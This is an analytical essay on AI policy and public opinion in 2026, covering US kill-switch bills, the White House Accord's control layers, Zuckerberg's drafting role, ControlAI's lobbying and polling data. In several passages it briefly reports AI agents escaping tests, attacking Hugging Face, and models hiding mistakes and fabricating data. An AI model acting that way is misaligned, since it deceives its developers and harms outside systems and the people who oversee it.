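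On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. The bill would have required a "kill switch" in any advanced model sold in the United States, and the developer, not the government, would have decided when to use it. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked the request. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's objection that an open-ended mandate might cover search engines and software that doctors use to check prescriptions. Paul offered a committee to study the danger instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

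Warner, a Democrat, wanted Congress to set safety protocols by the end of the year. He thought the bipartisan proposal from Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz was well meant but focused too much on reporting incidents after they happened: "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back." A Republican objection blocked his own bill in the week of the White House agreement. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that he would keep trying, and that two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and tax services, passed the Senate. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote on 29 September that talks on the Klobuchar and Cruz proposal had also stalled, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

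We can infer little from one senator's objection about how many others would have voted for a bill. But Trump had made his view clear enough to discourage Republicans from forcing the matter. On 14 September, he had dismissed the worries about AI as the latest hoax in a social media post.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Fifteen days later Trump had technology executives to lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon came but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That day he also ordered federal agencies to adopt "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name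 for artificial intelligence in general.

The text is about 300 words long and commits each company to four layers of control. The White House added dates to these layers on 3 December.

| Layer | What the company promised | Date added in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
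| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord contains no penalties, and in September it contained no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text as allowing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start," while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

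Outside auditing is the most substantial promise, but its value depends on details that the text leaves open. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company picks its own. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as the company intended, so weak controls could pass. Minimum standards would help, but the signatories are to work them out among themselves.

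OpenAI's signature was also awkward. Employees told the Times that Brockman, who signed for the company, was one of two executives who made many of its day-to-day decisions about security. Before OpenAI accepted the Accord's unenforceable audit, New York legislator Alex Bores had accused it of saying one thing in public and lobbying for another, because it had tried to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

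### Zuckerberg's draft

Zuckerberg told reporters outside the White House that "this is a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to," but he played a larger part in it than that remark suggested. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to the state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the major companies could agree on before their next meeting with Trump. He sent a draft to the other executives, and Huang gathered support for it.

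Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the Accord's chief architect. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, adds that two of the five said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. The published Accord is therefore not purely Zuckerberg's work, but it is still the clearest instance of drafting influence by a developer's chief executive since 2019. In the other cases, the evidence was that officials later wrote something similar to what a company had requested, whereas here several people independently identified the man who circulated the draft.

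Zuckerberg had a stake in which kind of oversight the White House chose. Over the summer, officials had been discussing an independent body that would test advanced models for security risks before release. They based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a nonprofit that polices American stockbrokers. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and senior members of the administration supported it. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic summary of another Politico report, says that Zuckerberg told Trump by phone in mid-August that he opposed the plan. Trump had suggested the call. Sacks, with Musk's support, was promoting a voluntary scheme modelled on Hollywood's trade association.

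The Accord is much closer to the voluntary scheme than to the independent body, though that does not prove it ended the stronger plan. Trump said on the day of the lunch that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, and on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group will consult consumer, public interest and religious organisations as well as AI companies. But anyone who argued for compulsory rules after September had to explain why the White House should not first see whether the companies kept their promises.

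None of these accounts attributes Zuckerberg's role to a Meta model or product. They describe a seat at a dinner, a president who takes his calls and an ally in Huang, the sort of influence that large companies had long before AI. Meta suspended Trump from Facebook and Instagram in 2021, as NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) notes, but five years later the suspension no longer hindered Zuckerberg.

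### The December deadlines

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and announced the dates in the table above. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, appeared on the list in place of xAI. The dates make the promises easier to check, since by January anyone can ask whether a company has hired its auditor, but a company that misses a deadline still faces only embarrassment.

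### What reached the agenda

It is partly true that product failures put alignment on the political agenda during these months, and also partly true that the companies whose products had failed then wrote the response.

The Accord's first layer mentions alignment, which the June executive order and the White House's summary of the 2023 commitments had left out. Developers disclosed the agent incidents between June and September, and the Accord's clause about models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways describes almost exactly what had happened. Infosecurity Magazine made the same connection. The incidents were not the only cause, since developers' own calls to slow down and the release of much more capable models in September also raised alarm. But years of argument about loss of control had led to nothing comparable, and the clause is hard to explain without the Hugging Face incident.

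The company with the worst record did not write the accord. OpenAI signed a text that Zuckerberg had circulated and Huang had helped to shape. Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, but this neither gave Zuckerberg his influence nor took it away. Huang, by contrast, runs a company known mainly for selling chips. The drafters shared an interest in keeping oversight voluntary.

The response also defined the problem more narrowly. Under the Accord, companies are to monitor alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats," and the December announcement tied this to keeping models out of systems they should not enter. A company could satisfy that with better monitoring and stronger barriers around its tests. The models that hid their mistakes and made up data at OpenAI were also misaligned, but deceiving a developer falls outside the areas the signatories named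 unless the model also accesses someone else's computer or helps with a weapon.

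## Influence without a product: scientists and campaigners

Zuckerberg's part in the White House Accord owed little to any Meta model, but he ran one of the world's largest companies. Since 2023, scientists and campaigners have tried to change AI policy without a model or a large company behind them. Any influence they have gained weakens the case for building leading AI in order to be heard.

### Two appeals in the spring of 2023

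On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks.

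No frontier developer announced a pause in response to the letter, and Musk announced his own company, xAI, less than four months later. Legislators took more notice. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament, several of them working on the AI Act, wrote that they disagreed with some of the letter's more alarmist statements but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention, and they called for a global summit. The British government held one at Bletchley Park that November, but it also wanted to make Britain a centre for AI safety, so the letter was at most one cause of the summit.

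Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said recent models had made him think AI might surpass people much sooner than he had expected. His examples included GPT-4 and PaLM, a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny. Hinton attracted worldwide attention by leaving the industry, though the argument for building implies that he should have stayed. But his decades of research had also given him a reputation that few campaigners can match.

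On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, three executives who had not signed the pause letter. Their companies would have lost six months of work under the pause, whereas the extinction statement contained no specific demands.

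The executives' signatures were still useful to campaigners. ControlAI, a British campaign group, later asked legislators to sign its *Campaign Statement*, which relies on "CEOs of leading AI companies" having acknowledged the risk. Legislators can dismiss a campaigner as an alarmist more easily than they can dismiss someone who sells the technology. This is a benefit of having worried people in charge of AI companies, although signing required very little of them.

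### A scientific report and a Californian bill

In July 2023, the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman in May heard from Amodei and two computer scientists who had no product to release, Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

After the Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned Bengio to lead what became the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. He published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. About 100 experts worked on the 2025 report, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The report covers loss of control as well as misuse, but it makes no policy recommendations, leaving governments to decide how to respond.

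The report had little visible effect on Washington. Thirteen days after the January 2025 edition came out, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. By the autumn of 2026 he was telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop," according to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Between the two statements, officials had briefed him on Claude Mythos, and AI agents had escaped from their tests. What models had done seems to have influenced Vance more than the report did.

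Outside groups got further in California. The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored SB 1047 with the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that help develop it and campaign for it. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, a little over eight months after the extinction statement, and Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Newsom vetoed a softened version, but the sponsors had helped write stronger duties than OpenAI or Anthropic would endorse that July.

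### Briefing legislators one at a time

The best figures on direct outreach are for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). When it began contacting British legislators in December 2024, it had no connections to them. About three employees briefed legislators one at a time on the risk of extinction, then asked them to sign a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

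lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 legislators had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the cause signed after one. More than 10,000 emails from the public brought in only about five to ten signatures.

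The conversion rate is impressive, but it covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the message than their colleagues. There was no comparison group. The assessors also belong to an organisation that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclosed both facts.

They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including these two:

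| Campaign | Support | Time | Total staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators signed a statement | 16 months | 9 to 15 | Debates and proposed laws |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months | About 4 to 6 | Contributed to the Brexit referendum |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion | 3.5 years | About 120 to 150 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

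The assessment ranks ControlAI level with the People's Pledge for how quickly it won legislators' support, at about 94 a year against 87. That ranking depends on counting members of the devolved parliaments and the unelected House of Lords. Only about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters were MPs, or roughly 35 MPs a year. However, the People's Pledge had well-connected founders and a cause that 61% of the public already supported, while hardly any legislator had spoken about extinction from AI before ControlAI started.

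Some of the supporters who signed also took action in Parliament. Lord Hunt opened a Lords debate in January 2026 and thanked ControlAI for its help (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, the group's founder (Andrea, 2026) says it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries by March, and credits its work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

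Few people do this kind of work. One advocate who had lobbied Congress estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. He thought advocates should outnumber researchers, because developers' incentives were already well understood and changing them required political effort. He was arguing for more spending on advocacy, and his estimate depends on who counts as an advocate. But if he is roughly right, outsiders' limited success may be partly due to how few of them lobbied legislators.

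### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and the next month co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build only a safe superintelligence. The company looks like a natural test of whether a developer can be heard without releasing a product. It published no research in its first two years, and Sutskever's few interviews were its main public statements, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Investors still valued it at about $32 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company had raised $7 billion and might be about to reveal its first model.

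Safe Superintelligence has had almost no visible voice in policy. It did not sign the White House Accord and took no prominent part in the fights over state safety bills. But it seems hardly to have tried. The lack of a product can't by itself explain its absence, since more than a hundred legislators listened to ControlAI, which had no model and far less money.

The company did show that a developer can finance expensive research without selling anything, at least if its founder is as well known as Sutskever. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to invest only after getting rare access to the secret research, which was a private demonstration of sorts, though to an investor instead of officials. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that he now placed more weight on deploying AI gradually, because people struggle to imagine powerful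 AI until they can see it.

### Did products make the campaigners credible?

Someone who defends building AI could use Sutskever's point to counter the campaigners, arguing that legislators listened to them only because products had already made the danger visible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a widely read book on loss of control, in 2014, but few legislators took up the subject until after ChatGPT was released. The 2023 pause letter called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a newly released product.

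ControlAI, however, didn't need a spectacular demonstration to make early progress. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that the campaign had more than 100 parliamentary supporters by February 2026. The Lords debates and Sobel's amendment also came before Anthropic announced Mythos in April and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. But ChatGPT had been available for two years when the campaign started, and legislators already knew what a chatbot could do.

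Demands for a ban grew after the July incident. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. The bill would create criminal offences and require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

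In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison. ControlAI advised on this bill too, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. Sanders's office justified the bill by citing the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

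Products probably had to come first, but the campaigners did not have to release them. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT helped people who had no stake in the company and opposed its plans. A safety-minded founder could have left demonstrating the technology to OpenAI and spent the money briefing legislators.

### Amodei's backlash argument

Amodei thinks some campaigners did harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published early in 2026, he argues that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. They used language that reminded him of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. He writes that a backlash was "inevitable" and that the issue would become culturally polarised and therefore gridlocked. He recommends limited rules until there is evidence for stronger ones.

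The timing fits, since President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 and Altman was warning the Senate against heavy regulation by that May. But the backlash had other plausible causes, including a new president, competition from DeepSeek and lobbying by companies that preferred fewer rules. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas," and did not mention talk of extinction. Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement himself, was criticizing a style of argument often found on social media. His criticism is therefore also hard to test, and it need not apply to Hinton or Bengio.

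His prediction of polarisation has held up poorly. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Wiblin reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that almost 80% of Republican voters wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. Several Republican senators have led efforts to act, and Wiblin attributes the continuing gridlock largely to the president's veto. In Britain, ControlAI built its cross-party coalition during the years of the supposed backlash while talking openly about extinction.

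By the end of 2026, Amodei was asking for something closer to what the pause letter's signatories had wanted. On 30 November he proposed federal rules on the pace of advanced AI and said Anthropic would postpone training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people. Amodei can fairly say that he always tied stronger measures to stronger evidence, which had since grown, though the campaigners can reply that they asked for restraint before it became urgent. Miotti, ControlAI's founder, still considers a slower pace insufficient and wants an international ban.

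### How far outsiders got

Outsiders gained access to legislators, but much less to ministers, who control most of the parliamentary timetable. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, official records list at least 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza's assessment. At the department responsible for AI, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since ControlAI concentrated on ordinary legislators and ministers have many reasons to meet large employers.

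The campaigners also helped set the agenda by raising the risk of extinction, and then a ban on superintelligence, with legislators while most developers were asking for testing and disclosure. Their influence on drafting is easier to establish than most developers' influence, because SB 1047 had named sponsors and ControlAI openly wrote Sobel's bill. Developers more often negotiated over texts that others had started.

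Changing policy was much harder. The British government refused to support Sobel's ban. It also rejected an AI kill switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would make little progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. The Sanders and Casar bill faced a Republican Congress and a hostile president.

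The main exception is California's SB 53, which advocacy groups sponsored and which became law. But Anthropic endorsed that milder bill, and developers also supported the frontier safety laws in New York and Illinois. Outsiders may have needed a developer's support to win. Another possibility is that developers back bills once they expect them to pass, which would also fit Anthropic's late endorsement of SB 53.

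## What the public came to think of AI developers

A developer that hopes to make AI safer by influencing policy and debate needs people to believe what it says, and a popular product is poor evidence that they do. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026. In the same survey of 5,119 people, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

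### Concern before and after ChatGPT

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has asked nearly the same question about AI since before ChatGPT's release. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The percentages below come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

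| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The latest round covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and the following summer. GPT-4, the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction also came in those months, so the series does not measure people's reaction to the product separately from their reaction to the warnings. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, which suggests that many of the newly concerned knew it mainly by reputation.

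Over the next three years concern barely changed, while the share of adults using ChatGPT rose to 44% (Pew changed the wording of that question in 2026). Answers to other questions did change. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year.

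The agent incidents of summer 2026 seem to have changed opinion surprisingly little. In February, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, 63% of respondents told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64% thought it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The comparison is loose because the pollsters differ, but most people were evidently worried before the incidents.

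### Trust in the companies

Distrust of AI companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but it rose among supporters of one main party and fell among supporters of the other. The table gives the percentages of people with little or no confidence in the companies, using data from Gottfried and colleagues.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
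| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |

People tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it, which would explain most of the change in the lower half of the table. Democrats may also have come to view the companies less favourably because technology executives grew closer to President Trump, though the figures can't confirm this.

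Anthropic (2026) paid the pollster YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, a figure Anthropic had no obvious reason to understate. It was the lowest for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

People are less certain when they have to choose between a company and a politician. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a Morning Consult poll that asked US adults whose judgement on AI regulation they would trust more. In the poll, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive, and 40% were not sure. The network released the poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Members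 of Congress narrowly led even though Gallup (2026) found in June that 9% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in Congress, compared with 20% for large technology companies.

Changes in trust vary by brand. According to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), trust in xAI fell by 5.5 points, the largest drop of any brand, while trust in Google's Gemini rose by six. The fall is consistent with damage from the sexual images Grok generated. Trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every market the report tracked outside the rich English-speaking countries. In Japan, use and trust rose together, so the American pattern is not inevitable.

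### Heavy users and everyone else

Heavy users of AI trust its developers more than other people do, but this does not show that using AI causes the trust. In Anthropic's survey, the people who used AI every day both at work and at home, about 6% of respondents, trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did. They were also less inclined to want AI development slowed or stopped. In the Morning Consult poll, people who used AI several times a day preferred a chief executive's judgement on regulation to Congress's, by 44% to 34%.

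Nearly two-thirds of the heaviest users in Anthropic's survey described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. Someone who likes new technology will probably use more AI and think better of the people who make it, without either causing the other. Despite their trust, 74% of these users supported government involvement in AI, slightly more than the 71% of all Americans who did. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

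Comparisons by age suggest the opposite. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but 48% of those under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year among adults under 30, though its question covers any business that uses AI, not only developers. A study that followed the same people before and after they started using AI would be more informative than any of these comparisons.

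### Whose warning people believe

These polls mostly measure who people think should make decisions about AI, not whose warnings they find credible. Someone who would never let a tobacco company write health rules might still believe its admission that cigarettes are addictive. A developer's warning could be unusually persuasive because it seems to go against the company's interest, or unpersuasive because people distrust the company.

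Researchers could test whether the source of a warning affects how people judge it by showing randomly chosen groups the same warning, attributed to a developer for one group, an academic for another and an official for a third. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the dangers of advanced AI, although it would be fairly easy to run. Researchers have varied the source of messages about AI's effect on the environment, but people may judge those messages differently from warnings about advanced AI.

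Related experiments vary what people hear instead of who tells them. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) compared the effects of news about AI and news about other scientific advances on a sample of 1,491 Americans. *AI X-Risk in the News* measured people's concern before and after they saw articles or videos about extinction, and examined whether trust in the media outlet made a difference. Trust in a newspaper is a poor proxy for trust in a developer, though, because readers can trust the paper but distrust a chief executive it quotes.

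Academics do not automatically have an advantage either. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using an American panel from 2023 to 2025. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought the scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. But when Morning Consult asked whom people trusted to make decisions about AI, 54% trusted independent scientists a lot or some, more than any other group. Only 13% trusted AI companies' chief executives a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all.

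### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity with GPT-2 in 2019, and some people still suspect that developers call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful. After officials intervened in the releases of Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raised the concern that government restrictions were also great marketing for the industry, since customers would want a product that the government thought too powerful for them.

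In September 2026, Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill billions of people. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He thinks the warnings are sincere but wrong, arguing that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that larger language models will not be enough. In his view, developers can discuss disaster without engaging with technical detail by claiming that models will work out the missing steps themselves.

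He still thinks the belief does harm, because people who expect a race to decide humanity's fate care less about the damage they do. He compares the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a contest. He acknowledges that commercial pressure may have contributed, but after talking with people connected to the companies, he believes ideology mattered more.

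One of Newport's readers replied that between early 2026 and September, the best models had gone from scoring below 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, to solving it. Progress that fast makes it hard to be confident that superintelligence is many breakthroughs away. The same reader noted that models from Meta and Moonshot had also escaped from tests, which suggests that competition, and not only the beliefs of two companies, makes developers careless. But Newport's case for intervening against the companies does not depend on his forecast, because a government can regulate reckless testing whether or not superintelligence is possible.

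*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested a separate worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Its three experiments, with 10,800 participants, found no such distraction. That fits the survey Anthropic paid for, in which Americans worried most about losing jobs, and more about criminals misusing AI than about AI "going rogue." In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same share as in August 2025, so the September warnings don't seem to have increased that fear.

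When critics charge that AI developers' warnings are marketing, defenders can reply that the warnings hurt the companies that issue them. For example, Anthropic's alarming briefings about Mythos probably contributed to the export ban on Fable 5. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic is a poor example, because it punished the company for limiting military use, not for its warnings.

Defenders can also cite the documents a company files when it sells shares. The company must disclose serious risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them, so a danger described there carries more weight than a slogan. But lawyers write the risk sections broadly to protect the company, so readers can learn little from a long list of possible disasters about how likely executives think each one is.

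A warning can also hurt a company politically while helping it attract corporate customers and investors, who may like what voters fear. But the warnings have failed to win public trust. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. About 69% had followed the news that major developers were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, and 55% thought slowing down would be good. Yet 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Many people apparently agreed with the companies about slowing down without thinking better of them.

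### From opinion to policy

The next Reuters/Ipsos poll ended on 5 October, six days after Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord. It covered 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters. According to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 57% of voters thought the administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. The Accord had not satisfied most voters, though the poll does not show whether it reassured some of them.

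Majorities had favoured regulation for years. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI rules, cites an August 2023 YouGov poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves and 56% supported a federal agency. In August 2025, 68% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). These questions differ too much to show a trend. But Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has hardly changed since 2023.

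Majority opinion affects policy mainly when politicians expect to lose votes by ignoring it. In the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections, that pressure came largely from concerns about jobs and data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Legislators could respond to these concerns without knowing what alignment is. In the October poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% who saw illegal immigration as one, and 56% wanted limits on building data centres. GZERO Media reported that voters blamed data centres for higher energy prices, and candidates from both parties called for a pause in construction.

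Campaigners for AI safety have adapted to these priorities. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argued that the extinction statement had won attention but that talking directly about extinction would not build a public movement. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that July and August. The message that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face attack, and finally to future catastrophes. OpenAI's failure had given its critics a useful example, though focus groups are too small to show how many voters would respond this way.

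State legislatures offered a quicker route while Congress was deadlocked, and developers used public opinion there too, as Anthropic did with its Massachusetts poll. Anthropic also presented its national survey alongside its own proposal for mandatory independent testing. A company that few people trust can therefore still cite the public's distrust if it is asking for rules on itself, and it can choose which rules to emphasise. In the survey, 47% of respondents put holding AI companies legally liable for harm among their top three remedies, more than chose any other, while 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power.

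Public opinion has strengthened AI developers' critics more than the developers themselves, because the public favours outside control of them, which gives legislators a reason to vote for it. Public opinion has had less effect on President Trump, who postponed his executive order in May after a few phone calls.

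## How a release turns into influence: the cases compared

A few phone calls can hold up an executive order, so releasing a model is not the only way to influence AI policy. The table compares eleven cases to assess what a release adds. High-level access here means a meeting, briefing or hearing with national leaders, senior officials or legislators.

| Case | Kind of release | Time from release to high-level access | Highest influence reached | Risk the rule addressed | Whom the result favoured |
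|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Staged | 4 months, but OpenAI already had access | Agenda-setting, among researchers | Misuse (deepfakes) | Nobody in particular |
| First Claude, 2022 | None | Came without a release | Access | No rule | Nobody |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–23 | Public | 1 to 2 months | Agenda-setting | Mostly misuse | Smaller developers, which were exempt |
| Anthropic's biological tests, 2023 | Private demonstration | About 2 months after testing began | Drafting | Misuse (biological weapons) | Developers already running such tests |
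| Mistral's models, 2023 | Open-weight | Came before the release | Drafting, through France and Germany | None (an exemption) | Developers of open models |
| Llama, 2023–24 | Open-weight | Came before the release | Agenda-setting | No rule | Developers of open models |
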